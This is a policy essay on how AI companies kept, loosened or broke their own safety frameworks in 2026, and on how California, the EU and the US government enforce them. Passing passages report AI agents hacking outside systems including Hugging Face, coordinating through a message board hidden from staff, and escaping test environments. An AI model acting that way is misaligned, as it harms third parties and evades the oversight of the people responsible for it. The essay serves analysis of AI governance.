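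### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated that delaying pretraining by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The postponement is short because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

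The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept applying it to every new model as AI took over more of the research. Lifland's median estimate is that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates come from a model with very uncertain inputs, so comparing the measures is more useful than relying on any single number.

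Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a simpler calculation that assumes six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, and that no progress happens during the waits. Waiting 14 days per generation would then add 84 days in total. Häggström calls this hopelessly inadequate and faults Anthropic for refusing to adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days.

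Amodei's defence is that six weeks is a long time when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) mostly criticises Anthropic but accepts that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. CA23 also expects Anthropic's eventual lead to be less than a month. If that is right, Anthropic could not make many real delays without losing its lead.

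### Small lapses and missing reports

Companies have sometimes reported breaking their own rules. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing that its 2024 tests were three days late, since hardly anyone outside the company could have noticed. But it then extended the interval between tests instead of finding a way to meet the original deadline, and under the new interval the same tests would have been almost three months early.

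OpenAI, by contrast, made its monitoring rules stricter after a larger lapse. It had concentrated its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. For months before the Hugging Face break-in, its agents had left one another notes on a message board that employees didn't know about, Forlini reports. One difference between the two cases is that OpenAI's models had broken into other companies' systems, whereas Anthropic's late tests had no visible victim.

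A company that reports its own lapse also gets to describe it first. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who investigates AI companies. The list includes a letter to Congress in which Anthropic said that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence that the model had the wrong goals. Anthropic later retracted this explanation, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

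Other companies have released models without the safety information they had promised, as xAI did with Grok 4. Google DeepMind did not publish a safety report on its flagship model until weeks after releasing it in 2025, and the first version of the report contained few details. But Google's promise to the White House to report on its models had set no deadline.

Meta removed a possible conflict by relaxing its rule on "high"-risk models, so it could now release one with mitigations without breaking a promise.

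None of this shows that Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta released a model that had crossed a danger threshold without the required safeguards. The known breaches mostly concern reports, because outsiders can detect a missing report much more easily than a missing safeguard.

### Why the companies slowed down

The framework best explains OpenAI's restrictions on Astra, because it defined what counted as a dangerous model and gave the company a reason to act before release. It can't explain the timing of OpenAI's training pause. It also can't explain Anthropic's decisions, because Anthropic had dropped the relevant promise.

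Incidents and public pressure explain more. OpenAI's pause followed a hack that had already harmed another company, and Forlini notes that OpenAI's talk of "pacing" echoed a public letter that safety experts signed after the hack. CyberScoop reports that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also escaped from test environments over the summer. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in November a coalition declared that Anthropic was not a safe company and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

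Voters had also turned against AI in that month's midterm elections, and the incoming Democratic majority in the House had promised regulation. Under the pre-emption model, companies should tighten their voluntary rules when regulation threatens. But Amodei was asking Congress to regulate, so he was not simply trying to prevent a law, though he may have hoped to influence what the law required.

A more cynical explanation is that the companies gave up little by delaying. Thompson argues in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) that calls to slow down may be sincere, but that extra time would also help the leading companies deal with the imbalances that fast progress creates. The table shows how much work continued during each delay.

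| Measure | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on Mythos, to June 2026 | General access | Use by most Anthropic staff |
| OpenAI's two-week pause | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Other research and product work |
| OpenAI's large run, on hold until August 28 | The largest planned training run | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Pretraining of the next model | Research on better methods |
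| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new model to make later ones more capable | Use of older models, and safety research |

Investors did not seem to mind the November delay. Anthropic's shares rose by 7% to 8% in early trading after the announcement, having fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. This is weak evidence that the delay cost Anthropic little, since some investors may have been buying because its models seemed so capable. Nolan reports that rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend, and on December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet.

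The companies did give up some money and time. OpenAI now spends a fifth more on running the models it monitors, and it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". In reply to Calvin, Amodei listed decisions he said had cost Anthropic money, including delaying Mythos and blocking many questions about biology. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of those decisions.

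The low cost of the delays explains their form better than why they happened. A company that only wanted to look careful could have published a statement. Parekh writes that within hours of Amodei's September call to slow down, the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed it. Those endorsements committed them to very little. OpenAI and Anthropic went further, but they mostly chose measures that let their research continue.

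### What outsiders can check

Only Anthropic knew when it had planned to start pretraining its next model, so outsiders can't confirm that it lost six weeks. It might have needed some of that time anyway to prepare its data or computers. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its largest training run would have been ready before August 28. When OpenAI announced its new safeguards, it had not yet published a full technical account of the Hugging Face incident, so Forlini thought it difficult to judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

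Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within a company and have roughly the same access as an employee, could answer some of these questions. Amodei promised them permanent access in September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). CyberScoop names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as the first evaluators. With enough access, they could read the training schedule, check the logs for use of a new model during its first 14 days, and test whether the misuse classifiers were running.

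Anthropic chose to invite the evaluators and could reduce their access later. Their work will help the public only if they can publish findings that embarrass the company. METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress is an encouraging start, because it gave critics a reason to demand a longer delay.

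## How governments have turned AI companies' promises into duties

Until 2025, a company that broke its own safety framework risked criticism but not a fine. Governments have since given some of these promises legal force, mostly by requiring companies to write and follow a framework.

### From the White House to Seoul

AI companies made their first promises to a government in the 2023 White House commitments that Wang and colleagues studied. Those commitments didn't require a written policy on when a model would be too dangerous to release.

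At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish a safety framework. They agreed to define the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. Nobody could penalise a company that failed to publish. Zhu counts twelve developers that have published a framework, so at least four of the sixteen have not.

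California's 2025 law on frontier AI built on the voluntary frameworks. The legislature noted that the major developers already published them as "an industry best practice", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). It also found that some developers reported too little, or too inconsistently, to protect the public.

### What Europe and California require

Companies can choose whether to sign the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and Meta declined that year. But the EU's AI Act requires every company that sells a model with "systemic risk" in Europe to assess and reduce that risk, and signing the Code is the simplest way to show compliance. Companies can't opt out of California's law, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026.

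| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Signatories with systemic-risk models, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; the framework duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| What they must publish | A summary of the framework, where this helps to assess or reduce risk | The framework, and a report with each new model |
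| Regular review | At least every 12 months | At least once a year |
| After a revision | A changelog saying how and why the framework changed; the update goes to the EU's AI Office within five business days | After a "material modification", the new text and a justification within 30 days |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

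SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A large developer's framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the security of unreleased models.

One of the ten is the risk from models the company uses internally. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This addresses the gap left by frameworks that require tests only before release.

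Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the definition is narrow, and losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or gets hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would therefore probably qualify only if OpenAI's models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

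New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The act broadly follows California's approach but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It is due to take effect in January 2027. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, counted three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks by August 2026.

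### The state enforces what the company wrote

Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. It lists the subjects the framework must cover but sets no required level of safety for any of them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards," and developers need only explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Under section 22757.15, the attorney general can sue a company that fails to follow its own framework.

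If a company's framework promises to withhold any model that could help a novice build a biological weapon, the company breaks the law by releasing such a model. But if it first changes "will withhold" to "may withhold", the release no longer breaks its framework. The company has to publish the new wording and a justification within 30 days, but the law doesn't specify what counts as a good justification, so it would apparently be enough to say that competitors have released similar models.

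The company may not always have to publish even that much, because, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, the law does not define "material modification". Zhu's definition applies to each commitment separately, but California's rule applies to the framework as a whole, so a company could argue that changing one word in a long document was not material.

SB 53 lets a company weaken a promise in its framework, but not abandon the framework. The framework must still cover all ten subjects, and the company must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. The company also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

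Researchers had less control over the recombinant DNA rules than AI companies in California have over their own frameworks. A company there can relax its framework without anyone's approval, but the NIH's committee could refuse to make the guidelines voluntary, as it did after the 1981 proposal.

California's fine is also small for the companies that might pay it. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a framework, and 0.005% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. If delaying a model costs $10 million a week, a company certain to be caught would still lose less from a single fine than from a week's delay. But the attorney general might find many violations in one release, and bad publicity could cost more than the fine.

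The EU could fine the $20 billion company up to $600 million. A weaker framework also protects a company less in Europe, because the AI Act requires the company to reduce systemic risk whatever its framework promises. Regulators would still have to decide how much reduction is enough, and the framework is likely to be important evidence.

### Separate documents for regulators

Anthropic and OpenAI responded to these laws by writing compliance documents alongside their existing frameworks. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

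OpenAI designates the new document as its framework under California's law and describes it as meeting "baseline legal requirements". The document's firmest rule is that OpenAI will not deploy a model with unacceptable risks unless it adds enough safeguards. The promise to stop development at the Critical level is in the separate Preparedness Framework. The new document's highest cyber tier closely resembles that level, but the document contains no promise to stop development there.

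If California can enforce only the compliance document, OpenAI could break its promise to stop development without paying a fine. But SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The Preparedness Framework also fits that definition, so the attorney general could argue that both documents bind the company. The law's ban on misleading statements might also apply if OpenAI claimed to follow the Preparedness Framework when it didn't.

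Keeping a voluntary document separate from the legally binding one could be useful. A company that can be fined for breaking its promises may be reluctant to make ambitious ones, so a voluntary document lets it try out new precautions. But readers may assume that the more ambitious document is the binding one.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The framework has an itemised changelog and commits Anthropic to justifying each material update within 30 days. Zhu found that Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from its website portal, so readers can't check the changelog against the old text.

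When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it moved commitments on security audits into the compliance document. It did not explain the connection in its account of the revision. Zhu counts the move as a weakening, but the commitments may now be easier to enforce because they are in the document Anthropic wrote to satisfy the law. A reader who compared only the two versions of the main policy would not see that the commitments had moved.

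### Microsoft's longer review interval

Microsoft revised its framework in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. It had promised to discuss improvements every six months and now promises to do so every twelve. Microsoft said it made the change to align with its regulatory obligations.

California and the EU Code both set a minimum of one review every twelve months, so Microsoft could have kept its shorter interval without breaking either rule. It apparently took the legal minimum as a reason to review less often. This is a pressure-led change, because Microsoft cited a legal timetable and no evidence that yearly reviews work as well as more frequent ones.

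The practical loss may be small, because Microsoft can still revise the framework at any time, and two routine meetings a year might achieve no more than one careful review. Other companies have kept shorter intervals for some work. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. Microsoft's change shows that a legal minimum can lead a company to weaken a stricter promise, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

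### The US government intervenes in June 2026

The US government took a different approach in June 2026, when it began to influence releases directly. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The order stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release.

Anthropic showed the government its newest model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to *License to Model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. On June 12 the Commerce Department nevertheless imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees.

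An article in Lawfare explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign. It therefore shut off both models for all customers, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

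OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly. On June 26, at the government's request, it gave access only to a small group of partners. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". Twelve days after the limited release, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch.

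In both cases, the government changed a decision that the company's framework had left to the company. Anthropic had already chosen to release a guarded version of Mythos, and its cooperation did not prevent the shutdown. OpenAI accepted a government request without any public order, two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

Commentators with different politics called the result a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary programme had become an involuntary system of approval before release. Adam Conner reached a similar conclusion in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepted that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. His main objection was that the government finalised its framework in early August but refused to publish it,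 so a president could secretly block one company's model and let a competitor release its own.

In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered. This makes it hard to judge whether the government was responding to evidence or to politics. It also means companies can't tell from the framework what would satisfy the government, and outsiders can't check whether the framework treats competitors equally.

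According to the Lawfare article, the legal basis for the June order was most likely the government's export control regulations, and that argument is at least plausible. HSF Kramer notes that officials have historically used these powers mostly for technologies such as semiconductors. As with research grants in biology, a president could use an existing power to change the rules quickly, without waiting for Congress.

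Such controls could have drawbacks even if the risk is real. RANE warns that limits on releases and exports could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. A 19-day shutdown is too short to test that prediction, but customers abroad now know they could lose access to an American model overnight.

### The September accord

The government returned to voluntary promises on September 29, 2026. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

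1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and ensures that they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

The third layer goes further than SB 53, which requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors but does not require it to hire any. The fourth layer addresses governance, where Stelling and colleagues found the largest gap between typical frameworks and the best existing practice. However, Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of these practices.

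The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to a series of safety failures. The signatories and parts of the government disagreed about how much it had achieved. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility for safety.

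Under the pre-emption model, companies sign such promises to make legislation seem less necessary. The accord fits that model only partly, because it says that making its measures law might eventually make sense. By August, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had also each published proposals for federal legislation. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit the pace of development.

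Parts of the accord could become enforceable without a new law. SB 53 requires companies to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop such practices. If a company promised in its California framework to hire an outside auditor every year, the attorney general could sue it for failing to do so. A company that left this promise out of its framework would risk only its reputation by breaking the accord.

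### Does the law stop companies from loosening their rules?

Supporters of laws like SB 53 can point to cases where such laws have made companies' rules stricter. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but its compliance document covers harmful manipulation, including election interference, probably because the EU Code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must address. OpenAI has not yet set a firm threshold for this risk. It still calls its approach "exploratory" and relies mainly on monitoring after release.

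The laws also make companies explain changes to their safety frameworks. OpenAI now promises to publish a changelog with reasons within 30 days of a material update, and to show such updates to two boards or board committees. Before 2026 it could have revised its framework without explanation. Officials and journalists can use the published reasons to ask why a company no longer considers a safeguard necessary.

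The opposing argument is that these laws reward vague promises. A company that promises to test every model for three weeks can be fined for stopping after two, whereas one that promises "appropriate" testing is much harder to catch breaking its promise. If both spend the same amount on safety, the company with the clearer promise faces the greater legal risk.

OpenAI's compliance document contains some vague wording, such as a statement that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". But it also has firm deadlines, and OpenAI had already made outside testing discretionary in its Preparedness Framework before California passed SB 53. xAI likewise replaced many firm promises with "may" in August 2025, a month before the governor signed the law. Companies might have been anticipating the law, which a legislator had proposed that January, but they had other reasons to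 want flexibility. The law does seem to give companies an incentive to write vaguely, but there is little direct evidence yet that it has caused them to do so.

There is better evidence that the duty to explain revisions has not worked so far. Zhu found no drop in the share of unannounced changes after January 2026. xAI made 44 material changes to its framework in June 2026, 24 of which weakened it, and Zhu found no published account of the revision. If that document is the framework California's law requires of xAI, and the changes were material under that law, the company had to publish a justification within 30 days.

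Zhu argues that California and the EU both ask for the wrong thing, because California's justification and the EU's changelog can each leave out promises that the company weakened. Zhu proposes that companies list each material change and whether it strengthens or weakens their promises, so that readers can check the list against the text. A redline would meet this requirement automatically.

The EU's AI Office could begin such checks without a new law, because it already receives every update from signatories. A complete list would make it easier to notice when a company weakens a promise, but preventing this would require a minimum standard or an outside body that must approve changes.

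Congress has begun to consider federal rules. In July 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan and four cosponsors from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes as the oversight core of a longer draft bill. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that state and international rules already agree on requiring companies to publish a safety framework and update it regularly. It also notes that the government aims to replace the states' different laws with one federal law. A federal law could make the rules stricter if it set minimum safeguards, or looser if it overrode state laws and let companies set their own safeguards.
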